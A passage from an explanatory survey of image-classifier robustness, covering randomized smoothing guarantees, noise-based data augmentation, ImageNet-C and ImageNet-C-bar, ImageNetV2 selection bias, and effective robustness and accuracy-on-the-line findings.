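and for any other shape or direction it stays at least that high. The vote still returns "dog" as long as the share is above one half, which is certain if

$$\|\delta\|_2<\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p).$$

With $p=0.99$ and $\sigma=0.1$, the guaranteed distance is 0.23, so an attacker must change the clean photograph by at least that much to alter the label chosen by the vote $g$. The earlier example gave the same number, because $\Phi^{-1}(0.99)=-\Phi^{-1}(0.01)$, but there it was an upper bound on the median distance from a noisy copy to an error of the network $f$. The network itself may have an adversarial example at a distance of only 0.01, but this doesn't change the vote's label because a shift that small hardly changes the distribution of noisy copies.

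Computing the guarantee is slow because each photograph requires many runs of the network. The program also has to estimate $p$ from a limited number of copies. If $f$ classifies all of 10,000 copies as "dog", we can be 99.9% confident that $p$ is at least 0.9993, which guarantees a distance of $3.2\sigma$, or 0.32 when $\sigma=0.1$. The guaranteed distance grows very slowly with more copies.

Stronger noise would extend it further but also make the photographs harder to recognise. Ford and colleagues trained ImageNet networks at several noise levels and tested each at the level it was trained on. Accuracy was 73.9% at $\sigma=0.1$, 65.2% at 0.4 and 54.0% at 0.8. These figures are for single noisy copies. A vote may do somewhat better, but the trade-off remains.

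Smoothing also guarantees only that the label will not change, so if the vote mislabels the original photograph, it will mislabel the attacked one too. A distance of 0.23 is too small to cover most common corruptions, even on small images, because those in CIFAR-10-C typically have a length of around 1.

### Errors and attacks in EU law

The European Union's AI Act has separate rules for accidental errors and for attacks. Article 15(4) requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults or inconsistencies in the system or its environment (text from artificialintelligenceact.eu), which seems to include noisy sensors and bad weather. Article 15(5) requires them to resist attempts to exploit their weaknesses, and lists adversarial examples among the threats that providers must address where appropriate (official text as copied by the data-protection firm DATUREX). Evidence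 for one kind of robustness is therefore unlikely to satisfy both rules. It is unclear what evidence would satisfy either, because Article 15 sets no metrics or thresholds for robustness, as Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025) point out in *Lost in Vagueness*. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, the rules for high-risk systems do not apply until 2 December 2027 in listed fields such as employment and education, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Technical standards are supposed to supply the missing detail, but by October 2026 the European standards bodies had published only one, on quality management.

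## Training on noise and how far the benefit reaches

The simplest way to prepare a network for noisy photographs is to add noise to the photographs it trains on. This is a form of *data augmentation*, training on altered copies of the training examples. Developers can't train on every kind of corruption, so it matters whether training on one also helps with others. Two studies found seemingly opposite results.

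### Two results that seem to conflict

Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, compared how well networks and people recognise distorted photographs. They grouped some of ImageNet's labels into 16 everyday categories, such as dog, car and chair. Volunteers in a laboratory saw each photograph for a fifth of a second and then clicked on a category. The experiments covered twelve types of distortion and produced 82,880 answers. Three networks trained on ordinary photographs did about as well as people on simple colour changes, but people did better on all the other distortions, by a wide margin for noise, blur and rotation. In strong noise, one of the networks, ResNet-152, classified almost every image as a bottle.

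Geirhos and colleagues then trained ResNet-50 networks from scratch, each on a single distortion. Each network easily beat the volunteers on the distortion it was trained on, but on other distortions the training sometimes helped slightly and sometimes did harm. The worst failure involved two types of noise that look much alike to people. A network trained on salt-and-pepper noise performed close to chance on uniform noise, which adds a random number from a fixed range to each pixel. A network trained on uniform noise did equally badly on salt-and-pepper noise.

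Adding more distortions to the training did not solve the problem. Two further networks were each trained on every distortion except one of these two types of noise. They did well on everything they had trained on, but got only 11 to 14% right on the noise left out of their training. Random guessing would give 6.25%, and a network specialised in that noise scored above 70%.

Rusak and colleagues found a much wider benefit. They started with a ResNet-50 that had already trained on ImageNet and trained it further, adding Gaussian noise to half of the images in each batch. The best noise level was about $\sigma=0.5$. They also tried speckle noise, a grain that is stronger in bright areas, and a small second network that learned to generate whatever noise the classifier handled worst. The table gives accuracy on ImageNet-C in percent:

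| Training | All fifteen corruptions | The twelve that are not noise |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 39.2 | 42.3 |
| Speckle noise | 46.4 | about 44.6 |
| Gaussian noise, $\sigma=0.5$ | 49.4 | 47.1 |
| Noise generator | 51.1 | 47.7 |
| AugMix (mixtures of several image edits) | 48.3 | 50.4 |

The last column matters most, because networks trained on noise had an obvious advantage on the three noise corruptions. Training on Gaussian noise raised accuracy from 27% to 38% on glass blur, from 45% to 55% on pixelation, and from 39% to 47% on defocus blur.

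The gain of 4.8 points probably slightly overstates the benefit, since Rusak and colleagues chose the noise level using results on ImageNet-C. Speckle noise, which the benchmark sets aside for tuning, gave a gain of about 2 points. Beyond a certain level, more robustness to noise also added little robustness to other corruptions. The median length of Gaussian noise that caused an error was 39.0 for the ordinary network, 74.8 after Gaussian training and 136.7 after training with the noise generator. The increase from 74.8 to 136.7 came with a gain of only 0.6 points on non-noise corruptions.

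Ford and colleagues found that noise training added fewer than 4 points under Gaussian noise on the benchmark's released JPEG files, but JPEG compression can't be the whole reason for this weak result. Rusak and colleagues tested on the same files, and noise training raised their network's accuracy from 29% to 58%, even though that network had also trained only on uncompressed noise. Ford and colleagues had trained a different network from scratch, with noise in every image and a noise level drawn at random between 0 and 0.4. Nobody has shown which of these differences matters.

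Rusak and colleagues attribute the conflict between their results and those of Geirhos and colleagues to the strength of the noise, which was far greater in the earlier study. Salt-and-pepper noise in that study replaced up to 95% of the pixels, while impulse noise, the nearest equivalent in ImageNet-C, replaces at most 27% of the colour values. The earlier study also added uniform noise to greyscale images after cutting their contrast to 30%, which makes the same amount of noise more than three times as strong relative to the image.

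But Rusak and colleagues trained on heavy noise too. At $\sigma=0.5$, about 32% of mid-grey values turn fully black or fully bright, more than at ImageNet-C's top severity. So the strength of the *test* noise seems to matter more, and all the Gaussian noise in ImageNet-C is weaker than the noise their network trained on.

*A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues, 2019) supports this. They trained networks on all but one of the CIFAR-10-C corruptions and tested each network on the missing one. Geirhos and colleagues got 11 to 14% with nearly the same design, but this experiment used tiny images and much weaker noise. Accuracy on unseen impulse noise was 90.2%, compared with 54.3% for an ordinary network, and accuracy improved on 12 of the 13 corruptions they could test this way. So training on one noise can prepare a network for another,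 at least when the noise is moderate.

### Why noise training hurts on fog and contrast

The benefit of noise training does not extend to fog and contrast. In the experiment by Rusak and colleagues, noise training left accuracy on the contrast corruption at 39% and lowered accuracy on fog from 46% to 44%. Other researchers saw much larger losses, which Yin and colleagues tried to explain.

Their explanation treats a picture as a sum of waves, or regular stripes of light and dark. Wide stripes (low frequencies) make up broad patterns, such as a bright sky above dark ground, and narrow ones (high frequencies) make up fine detail, such as fur. For example, a row of four pixels with values 0.4, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.6 is a constant 0.5 plus a stripe that alternates between −0.1 and 0.1. Averaging neighbouring pixels, as blur does, removes the stripe and keeps the constant.

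In natural photographs, the low frequencies that form broad patterns are much stronger than the high frequencies that form fine detail. Gaussian noise is equally strong at every frequency, so it obscures the fine detail first. A network trained on noisy photographs can learn little from fine detail and comes to rely on broad patterns. This should help against corruptions that mostly damage fine detail, such as noise and many kinds of blur. Fog and reduced contrast mostly change the broad patterns, so they should harm this network more than one trained on clean photographs.

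To test this, Yin and colleagues added a single wave at a time to CIFAR-10 images:

$$x'=x+r\,v\,U_{i,j}.$$

Here $U_{i,j}$ is a wave with norm 1 whose direction and width depend on $i$ and $j$, $v=4$ sets its strength, and $r$ is randomly 1 or −1. The ordinary network was sensitive to all but the widest waves. Noise training and adversarial training made networks far less sensitive to narrow waves but somewhat more sensitive to the widest ones. When the researchers added noise made only of the widest waves, the ordinary network had less than half the error rate of the other two.

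The same pattern appears in accuracy on CIFAR-10-C, in percent:

| Images | Ordinary | Noise training | Adversarial training | Fine detail filtered out | AutoAugment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 96.3 | 93.7 | 87.3 | 92.4 | 96.9 |
| Shot noise | 67.7 | 92.3 | 82.8 | 74.5 | 78.3 |
| Glass blur | 56.8 | 80.5 | 80.2 | 87.7 | 76.2 |
| Motion blur | 80.8 | 77.2 | 80.5 | 86.1 | 84.9 |
| Fog | 90.0 | 71.9 | 72.6 | 81.9 | 94.6 |
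| Contrast | 82.3 | 57.0 | 77.0 | 69.2 | 95.3 |
| Average of all fifteen corruptions | 77.3 | 82.9 | 81.0 | 83.0 | 86.1 |

Noise training raised average accuracy by 5.6 points, but it almost tripled the error on fog, from 10.0% to 28.1%. The mean corruption error (mCE), measured here relative to the ordinary network, improved only from 100% to 98%, because mCE compares errors as ratios. Averaging over five severities also hides the worst cases. Ford and colleagues found that their adversarially trained model was 55.3% accurate on the strongest contrast change, compared with 85.7% for their ordinary network, which was different from the one used here.

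The column for filtered images is the best evidence for the frequency account. Yin and colleagues put a filter that removes fine detail in front of a network and trained it without noise. As the account predicts, the network became more accurate on noise and blur and less accurate on fog and contrast. But it lost 13 points on contrast and 8 on fog, while the noise-trained network lost 25 and 18. Ignoring fine detail may therefore explain only about half of the damage, though a stricter filter might have caused larger losses. Another possible cause is that a strong contrast reduction leaves only faint differences between pixels, which noise training teaches a network to ignore.

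The account also failed a direct test. If only frequency mattered, training on noise with the same frequencies as fog should help against fog. Yin and colleagues built such noise by giving each wave the strength it typically has in the fog corruption. Training on it lowered accuracy from 96.1% to 90.9% in the mildest fog and from 74.3% to 46.3% in the thickest. The researchers suggest that a network can learn to ignore fine detail but not broad patterns, since photographs consist mainly of broad patterns. The noise also matches fog only in the strength of each wave, not in how the waves line up, so it forms random blotches instead of a smooth veil.

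This trade-off is avoidable. AutoAugment is a set of image edits that a search program chose for high accuracy on clean images. Yin and colleagues removed its brightness and contrast edits because these also appear in the benchmark. Even without them, AutoAugment improved accuracy on fourteen of the fifteen corruptions, including fog and contrast. Even noise training can cause only small losses if developers do it carefully. On ImageNet, Yin and colleagues' noise training lowered accuracy from 57.2% to 47.4% on fog and from 44.5% to 35.8% on contrast. The losses in Rusak and colleagues' experiment were at most 2 points, perhaps because half of their training images stayed clean.

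### Minimal sample distance

A training edit can resemble a test corruption in ways other than frequency. In *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) looked for a more general measure of resemblance. They had noticed that CIFAR-10 networks became more robust to motion blur after training on shifted or rotated pictures, but not after training on recoloured ones. None of these networks had trained on blur, but the training program often overlaid several altered copies of a picture, and a few overlaid shifted copies look very much like motion blur.

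To compare image edits with each other, Mintun and colleagues gave each edit a position in feature space. Write $\phi(x)$ for the features of picture $x$ in the last hidden layer of an ordinary network. The feature vector of an edit $T$ is the average change that it causes:

$$v(T)=\mathbb{E}_x\big[\phi(T(x))-\phi(x)\big].$$

Subtracting the clean features removes most of what is specific to each picture. Two edits are similar if they shift the features in the same direction by the same amount, even if they change the pixels differently.

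A training scheme usually applies many random edits, and a corruption also varies from picture to picture. One obvious way to compare them is the distance between their means, $\|\bar v_{\text{train}}-\bar v_{\text{test}}\|$. Mintun and colleagues instead proposed the *minimal sample distance*. They draw a large set $A$ of edits from the training scheme and find the one closest to the average version of the corruption:

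$$\text{MSD}=\min_{a\in A}\ \|v(a)-\bar v_{\text{test}}\|.$$

An invented example shows why the minimal sample distance works better than the distance between means. Suppose that impulse noise always has the feature vector (4, 0) and motion blur always has (0, 3), so they are 5 apart. A training scheme applies impulse noise to 1% of the pictures and motion blur to the rest. Its mean is (0.04, 2.97), which is 4.95 from impulse noise, so judging by the distance between means, the scheme should be almost useless against impulse noise. But among 100,000 sampled edits, about 1,000 are impulse noise, so the minimal sample distance is 0.

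The error of real networks follows the minimal sample distance. When Mintun and colleagues trained on mixtures of impulse noise and motion blur, the error on impulse noise stayed low until almost none of the training pictures contained it. They attribute this to networks' ability to memorise rare examples. A varied training scheme scores poorly on the distance between means because edits that don't resemble the corruption pull the mean away from it, although those edits do little harm.

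For a larger test, they took nine simple edits, five that change a picture's geometry and four that change its colours. Including or omitting each edit gives $2^9=512$ training schemes. They trained networks with these schemes and, for each corruption in CIFAR-10-C, compared how the schemes ranked by distance and by error. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, was above 0.6 for 12 of the 15 corruptions. It was highest for impulse noise (0.90) and motion blur (0.86), and lowest for pixelation (0.35), JPEG compression (0.33) and brightness (0.27). The results were similar with features from a different network, although the correlation for snow fell from 0.65 to 0.53.

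Correlations of this kind could also arise because some schemes have more edits than others. A scheme with more edits is more likely to include one close to the corruption, so its minimal sample distance tends to be smaller. It also gives the network more varied training, which might lower the error even if no edit resembles the corruption.

Another experiment by Mintun and colleagues largely avoids this problem because it compares equally large sets of edits. They sampled 100,000 edits from AugMix, ranked them by their distance to the CIFAR-10-C corruptions, and trained networks on sets of the closest, the most distant or random edits. About 100 of the closest edits were enough to beat training on AugMix's whole range by about 1 point. Training on the most distant edits was about 5 points worse. Resemblance to the test corruptions therefore does matter, but a scheme can include many unrelated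 edits without losing much accuracy.

### ImageNet-C-bar

If training edits help mainly with corruptions that resemble them, good scores on ImageNet-C may partly reflect a chance similarity between the edits and the benchmark's corruptions. Developers usually exclude any edit that also appears in the benchmark, but similar ones can remain. Patch Gaussian, for example, adds noise to a square patch of each training picture. It turned out to be close to the benchmark's glass blur, which shuffles nearby pixels at random.

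Mintun and colleagues therefore built a second benchmark, ImageNet-C-bar (written ImageNet-$\bar{C}$), from corruptions unlike the original ones. They programmed 30 new corruptions and kept the ten furthest from ImageNet-C in feature space. These include checkerboards, concentric waves, several cloudy kinds of noise and a distortion like light passing through water. They chose the severities so that an ordinary ResNet-50 would have about the same accuracy on both benchmarks, and they fixed the selection before looking at results for special training methods.

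The table shows average error in percent, with the corruptions applied in memory. The last column is the part of each method's improvement over ordinary training that remains on the new benchmark:

| Training | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-C-bar | Change | Improvement that remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.1 | 57.7 | −0.4 | |
| AutoAugment | 55.0 | 55.7 | +0.7 | 65% |
| Pictures in other artistic styles | 52.4 | 55.8 | +3.4 | 33% |
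| AugMix | 49.2 | 52.4 | +3.2 | 60% |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3 | 56.6 | +7.3 | 13% |
| Noise generator | 48.8 | 53.9 | +5.1 | 41% |
| DeepAugment | 46.6 | 51.0 | +4.4 | 58% |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 41.0 | 48.3 | +7.3 | 55% |

Every method did worse on the new corruptions but still beat ordinary training. Methods with the same rise in error can keep very different shares of their benefit. Error rose by 7.3 points for both Patch Gaussian and the combination of DeepAugment with AugMix, but Patch Gaussian lost nearly all of its benefit, while the combination kept more than half of a much larger one and was still the best method in the table. (DeepAugment alters training pictures by distorting their features inside another network.) The methods that rely on noise kept less of their benefit than those that mix many kinds of edits.

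The new benchmark is not simply harder. Mintun and colleagues also tested five networks whose robustness came mainly from other sources, such as a better design or more training data. Three did better on ImageNet-C-bar than on ImageNet-C, by 2.3 to 3.4 points, and the other two did worse by at most 1.1 points.

The exact figures depend heavily on which ten corruptions the benchmark contains. Every method helped with "blue noise sample", a scattering of dark pixels that closely resembles impulse noise, and Mintun and colleagues say that its large distance from ImageNet-C may be a failure of their measure. No method reduced the 76.7% error on "inverse sparkles" by more than 2.4 points. If the benchmark left out blue noise and the checkerboard, the error would be 57.3% for AutoAugment and 57.2% for Patch Gaussian, almost the same as the 57.4% for ordinary training. It would be 54.3% for AugMix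 and 49.8% for AugMix combined with DeepAugment.

Mintun and colleagues compare the edits with training examples and the corruptions with test examples, which developers keep out of training in ordinary machine learning. ImageNet-C has only fifteen corruptions, so it is easy to tune a method to the benchmark by accident. They recommend keeping a separate set of corruptions, unlike these fifteen, for the final test. The four extra corruptions that come with ImageNet-C for tuning don't solve the problem, because they resemble the main fifteen.

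### How much noise to train on

Developers who know how noisy the test images will be should train on about the same amount of noise, according to Tahmassebpur, Bhuiyan and colleagues (2026) in *Neural networks become centroid classifiers when trained on heavily corrupted inputs*. They trained small networks on MNIST's handwritten digits, replaced each pixel with a random grey value with probability $p$, and varied $p$ separately for training and testing. For each level of test noise, networks did best when trained on a similar level. They were therefore less accurate on clean digits if they had trained on noisy ones, and vice versa.

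If the test level is unknown, they recommend training at $p\approx0.65$, which gave the highest accuracy averaged over all test levels from 0 to 1. That average gives equal weight to tests with 5% and 90% of the pixels replaced. For a camera that rarely produces heavy noise, a lower training level would presumably be better.

Rusak and colleagues found that training at the test's noise levels worked better than training with stronger noise, but only when the test corruption was itself noise. When they trained with $\sigma$ drawn at random from the five levels that ImageNet-C uses, accuracy on the three noise types was 64 to 67%. Training at $\sigma=0.5$, above all five levels, gave 57 to 59%. On the other twelve corruptions, the stronger noise gave higher accuracy, 47.1% compared with 45.2%. The right amount of training noise therefore depends on whether developers want protection against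 that noise or hope to improve accuracy on other corruptions too.

Even a network trained on the same noise it is tested on loses accuracy. Ford and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on images with noise of $\sigma=0.15$ until it labelled 99.9% of them correctly. Its accuracy on new images with the same noise was 77.5%, compared with 95% for an ordinary network on clean images.

Very heavy noise changes what a network learns. With 80% of the pixels replaced in training, the networks of Tahmassebpur and colleagues still labelled about 70% or more of clean test images correctly, on MNIST and on two similar collections. The researchers showed mathematically that, as the noise approaches 100%, a very wide network reduces to a simple rule. It compares the test image with the average training image of each class and picks the best match. For a test image with pixel values $x_k$, it chooses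 the class $i$ that maximises

$$\frac{1}{d}\sum_{k=1}^{d}x_k\,(\bar x^{\,i}_k-\bar x_k),$$

where $d$ is the number of pixels, $\bar x^{\,i}_k$ is the average of pixel $k$ over the clean training images of class $i$, and $\bar x_k$ is its average over all classes. The network never sees the clean images, but random noise largely cancels out over thousands of noisy ones. With 5,421 training images per digit, averaging makes the noise about 74 times weaker, while the faint trace of the digit remains. In experiments, wide networks followed this rule closely when at least 90% of the pixels were noise.

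The rule works for digits because they are centred and similar in size, so the average of many 3s still looks like a 3. A dog can be anywhere in a photograph, so the average of a thousand dog photographs is little more than a blur. We should therefore be careful about applying the recommended level of 0.65, or the networks' tolerance of extreme noise, to ordinary photographs.

### Robustness that appears early in training and fades

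Networks may also become partly robust without any noise in training, and then lose some of that robustness. In *Robustness Emerges Early in Training Dynamics, but Is Not Preserved*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) followed a ResNet-18 during ordinary training and compared its features for clean and corrupted versions of the same photographs. In the layers nearest the input, the two sets of features were most similar early in training and gradually became less so. This similarity did not decline in the deeper layers.

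Yang and colleagues tried two ways to keep this early robustness. One stops updating the layers near the input after the first part of training, while the rest keep learning. The other restores those layers to a copy saved earlier and then lets them change very slowly. For a ResNet-50 without special augmentation, freezing the layers raised accuracy on ImageNet-C from 39.2% to 42.5%, and restoring the copy raised it to 43.1%. These gains are smaller than those Rusak and colleagues got from Gaussian noise, but neither method uses noisy images, so the gains can't come from training edits that resemble the test corruptions.

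Their explanation is that later training erases robust features the network had already learned. One of their own tests casts doubt on this. They froze the layers at different points from epoch 0 to epoch 40 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), and robustness was slightly better the earlier they did so. Layers frozen at epoch 0 keep their random starting values, so they have no learned features to protect. Freezing may instead help by preventing these layers from learning to detect fragile fine detail. That would fit the frequency account, and Yang and colleagues found that their networks made fewer errors on pictures with added waves of middle and high frequency.

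The improvement is also uneven across benchmarks. For a wide ResNet-50 trained on 100 ImageNet classes, restoring the early layers lowered the mCE by 16.5 points on ImageNet-C but by only 6.1 on ImageNet-C-bar. Yang and colleagues then combined their two methods with five common training techniques, including AugMix and AutoAugment. All ten combinations improved the score on ImageNet-C, but six slightly worsened the score on ImageNet-C-bar. Nine lowered accuracy on clean photographs, mostly by about 2 points.

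## New photographs and the limits of synthetic noise tests

Programs produced the corruptions in ImageNet-C and ImageNet-C-bar by altering existing photographs. Networks also lose accuracy on new, unaltered photographs. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a second ImageNet test set, ImageNetV2, by repeating the steps that had produced the first. It has 10,000 photographs, ten for each label. Accuracy was roughly 11 to 14 percentage points lower on ImageNetV2 than on the original test set, whereas each network would have scored about the same on a perfect copy.

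### How the new test set was made

The original photographs came mostly from searches on Flickr, a photo-sharing site. Recht and colleagues searched Flickr again for photographs uploaded at around the same time as the originals. Many search results don't show the right object, so the team paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to sort them, as the ImageNet project had done. Each worker saw a grid of 48 photographs and clicked on those that matched a label. At least ten workers judged each photograph, and the share who clicked on it is its *selection frequency*. A clear picture of a goldfish might reach 100%, while a picture of a murky pond with a fish somewhere in it might reach 40%.

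The grids also contained some of the original test photographs. This let Recht and colleagues estimate the distribution of selection frequencies among the originals and choose new photographs to match it. For example, if three in ten of the original goldfish photographs had selection frequencies between 60% and 80%, they chose three of the ten new ones from that range. Finally, they removed mislabelled photographs by hand.

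These are some of the accuracies, in percent:

| Network | Original test | New test | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.5 | 44.0 | 12.5 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2 | 61.9 | 12.3 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3 | 67.0 | 11.3 |
| PNASNet | 82.9 | 72.2 | 10.7 |

The ranking of the networks hardly changed. A similar experiment on CIFAR-10, with 2,000 new pictures, lowered accuracy by 3 to 15 points.

### Why accuracy fell

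Chance can't explain a loss this large, because an accuracy measured on 10,000 photographs is uncertain by at most about 1 point. A more worrying possibility was that researchers had overfitted to the original test. They had spent years keeping the designs that scored well on it, so its scores might have been too high. In that case, we would expect the newest networks to lose the most. They lost slightly less, and a straight line fits the results well:

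$$\text{acc}_{\text{new}}=1.11\times\text{acc}_{\text{old}}-20.2.$$

Networks scored about 1.1 percentage points higher on the new test for each extra point of accuracy on the old one. Recht and colleagues concluded that overfitting was unlikely to have caused the drop in accuracy, although they could not rule out a form of it that lowers every network's accuracy by the same amount. They thought the new photographs were slightly harder to classify, probably because of small differences in how people had selected them.

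Two more test sets, drawn from the same pool of photographs, show how much selection matters. On the set limited to photographs with a selection frequency of at least 70%, the average loss in accuracy was 3.2 points instead of 11.8. On the set made up of the ten most frequently selected photographs for each label, accuracy was 2.1 points higher than on the original test. All three sets were correctly labelled, so the choice of photographs shifted accuracy by about 14 points.

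The matched photographs had an average selection frequency of 73%, compared with 71% for the originals, so they should not have been harder. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) found in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* that the matching had introduced a bias, because ten workers give only a rough estimate of a photograph's true selection frequency.

They compare this with matching coins from two piles, one of two-headed coins and one of fair coins. We flip every coin ten times and keep the fair coins that land heads every time, about 1 in 1,024. Their records match those of the two-headed coins, but each still has only a 50% chance of landing heads on the next flip. Similarly, a photograph from the unfiltered Flickr pool with nine clicks out of ten was probably lucky. An original photograph with nine clicks had already passed an earlier selection, so its score was less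 likely to be due to luck.

In a simplified model by Engstrom and colleagues, the matched set behaves like a mixture. If $n$ workers judge each photograph, a share

$$\frac{n}{n+\alpha+\beta}$$

has the quality of the originals, and the rest has the quality of the Flickr pool. The numbers $\alpha$ and $\beta$ describe how selection frequencies are spread in the pool. With both set to 2, ten workers give a share of 71%, and forty workers give 91%.

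Engstrom and colleagues then showed both test sets to new workers, 40 per photograph. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the originals and 80.7% for the new photographs, so the new ones were harder to recognise. After correcting for this difference, they estimated that 3.6 points (± 1.5) of the average 11.7-point drop in accuracy remained unexplained. That estimate depends on a statistical model of the workers' answers, and a different correction left 4.6 points unexplained. Under either correction, how the photographs were selected seems to explain most of the drop.

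The networks still lost those points on unaltered, correctly labelled photographs, so the drop matters to anyone who wants to use them. But the evidence from ImageNetV2 that networks lose accuracy on new photographs *of the same difficulty* is much weaker than it first appeared.

### Effective robustness

Effective robustness, like the relative mCE, is meant to separate robustness from general accuracy. Instead of using AlexNet as the baseline, Taori and colleagues compare each network with a line fitted through 78 networks that had no special training for robustness. Write $\text{acc}_1$ for accuracy on the standard test, $\text{acc}_2$ for accuracy on the shifted test, and $\beta(x)$ for the height of the line at a standard accuracy of $x$. The *effective robustness* of network $f$ is

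$$\rho(f)=\text{acc}_2(f)-\beta(\text{acc}_1(f)).$$

Suppose a hypothetical network scores 80% on the old ImageNet test and 71% on the new one. The line from Recht and colleagues predicts $1.11\times80-20.2=68.6\%$ on the new test, so the network's effective robustness is 2.4 points. A second hypothetical network scores 82% and 71.5%. It is more accurate on both tests, but the line predicts 70.8%, so its effective robustness is only 0.7 points.

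A network can have high effective robustness and still not be useful. If an ordinary network on the line scores 76% on the original test and 64.2% on the new photographs, and special training lowers those scores to 60% and 50%, the line predicts 46.4% on the new photographs for the retrained network. Its effective robustness is therefore 3.6 points, even though it makes many more errors on those photographs than before. Taori and colleagues therefore also report *relative robustness*, the change in accuracy on the shifted test, which is −14.2 points here. They found this pattern in adversarially trained networks on a test of similar-looking video frames that counts only the worst frame, where effective robustness averaged 6.7 points and relative robustness averaged −8.5.

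This straight line in percentages can't hold everywhere, because it predicts negative accuracy for any network below 18% on the old test. Researchers usually get a better fit by first applying $\Phi^{-1}$, the inverse bell-curve function from the half-space formula, to the accuracies. This turns 50% into 0, 84.1% into 1 and 97.7% into 2. On this scale, AlexNet lost 0.31 on ImageNetV2 and PNASNet lost 0.36, although PNASNet lost fewer percentage points. Whether better networks lose less therefore depends on the scale. Engstrom and colleagues' correction also removed better networks' advantage in percentage points, giving a slope of 1.01 with an uncertainty of 0.09.

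### Accuracy on the line

The same regularity appears far beyond ImageNetV2. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained and tested more than 3,000 models, from simple nearest-neighbour classifiers to large networks. For many shifts, accuracy on the new data was almost a straight-line function of ordinary accuracy on the $\Phi^{-1}$ scale. The table gives $R^2$, the share of the variation that the line explains:

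| Training data | Shifted test | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, a rebuilt test set | 0.997 |
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10 | Synthetic fog | 0.990 |
| Satellite images, 2002 to 2013 | Images from 2016 to 2018, worst region | 0.984 |
| Wildlife cameras, networks first trained on ImageNet | Cameras in other places | 0.881 |
| Wildlife cameras, networks trained from scratch | Cameras in other places | 0.536 |
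| CIFAR-10 | Gaussian noise | 0.44 |

Training longer or on more data of the same kind moved a model along the line relating CIFAR-10 accuracy to CIFAR-10.2 accuracy, but not above it. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) reports a similar line for how often two models agree, which researchers can measure without labels.

Miller and colleagues explain how such a line could arise with a simple model. Two classes form bell-shaped clouds of points, and a linear classifier puts a flat border between them. Its accuracy is $\Phi(m/s)$, where $m$ is the distance from the centre of a cloud to the border and $s$ is the spread of the cloud in that direction. If a shift multiplies every $m$ by $a$ and every $s$ by $g$, then

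$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_2)=\frac{a}{g}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_1)$$

for every classifier, so all of them lie on one line. With $a=0.7$ and $g=1$, accuracies of 97.7% and 84.1% fall to 91.9% and 75.8%. The centres can also move in a random direction without disturbing the line much, because in a space with many dimensions a random direction is almost parallel to any given border.

Gaussian noise breaks this pattern because it adds the same spread in every direction, while real photographs vary much more in some directions than in others. A classifier with $m=2$ and $s=1$ and another with $m=0.2$ and $s=0.1$ are both 97.7% accurate. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 raises their spreads to $\sqrt{1^2+0.5^2}=1.12$ and $\sqrt{0.1^2+0.5^2}=0.51$, so their accuracies fall to 96% and 65%. Miller and colleagues tested this idea by giving the noise the same covariance as CIFAR-10 photographs, and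 $R^2$ rose from 0.44 to 0.93. A Gaussian noise test on CIFAR-10 can therefore reveal differences between networks that their clean accuracy does not predict.

The line also fails on some real shifts. In Camelyon17, models have to detect tumours in tissue images from several hospitals. Models that were about 95% accurate on the hospitals they had trained on ranged from about 50% accuracy, no better than guessing, to 95% at a new hospital. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2022) reports cases on this dataset, and on four of five others, where models with higher ordinary accuracy did worse on the shifted data. These models differed in their random starting values and length of training. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues show in *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) that noisy data combined with features irrelevant to the label can be enough to produce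 such a reversal.

Accuracy on new photographs also stops rising linearly with ImageNet accuracy when the photographs are chosen because a network misclassified them. ImageNet-A contains only photographs that a ResNet-50 got wrong. Taori and colleagues found that networks less accurate than ResNet-50 on ImageNet scored close to chance on ImageNet-A, while above that level each extra point of ImageNet accuracy came with at least 8 more points on ImageNet-A.

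### Whether synthetic robustness carries over

Taori and colleagues used effective robustness to test whether networks that withstand artificial corruptions also do better on real shifts. They evaluated 204 ImageNet networks in 213 test conditions. Many of the networks had special training, such as data augmentation or adversarial training, and 30 had trained on much more data. The synthetic tests included 38 corruptions, and the real ones included ImageNetV2, frames from videos, and ObjectNet, which shows everyday objects in varied scenes.

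Among the networks with special training or extra data, effective robustness on ImageNetV2 had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness to corruptions and −0.05 with robustness to attacks. Extra data helped most, but not reliably. Among networks more accurate than ResNet-50, one trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes had an effective robustness of 2.1 points on ImageNetV2, but another trained on 300 million images had −0.23 points. Taori and colleagues concluded that averages over synthetic corruptions are weak predictors of robustness to natural shifts.

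ImageNetV2 may be a poor test of whether noise training helps. Its photographs aren't especially noisy or blurred, so a network that handles noise well has no obvious advantage on them. The differences in effective robustness are also only a few points, and sampling error can be up to 1 point, which would weaken any correlation.

Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2020), in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, reached a more favourable conclusion with four new datasets. Real Blurry Images contains 1,000 photographs that they found on Flickr by adding "blurry" to the names of ImageNet objects. ImageNet-R has 30,000 paintings, toys, cartoons and other renditions of objects from 200 ImageNet classes. StreetView StoreFronts tests networks trained on North American shopfronts with pictures from other years, an older camera or France. DeepFashion Remixed varies the size, viewpoint and visibility of clothes.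 These are error rates, in percent, for ResNet-50 networks:

| Training | Synthetic blurs in ImageNet-C | Real Blurry Images | ImageNet-R | Shopfronts in France |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 65 | 58.7 | 63.9 | 56.7 |
| Speckle noise | 62 | 56.9 | 62.1 | 57.4 |
| Pictures in other artistic styles | 61 | 56.7 | 58.5 | 59.3 |
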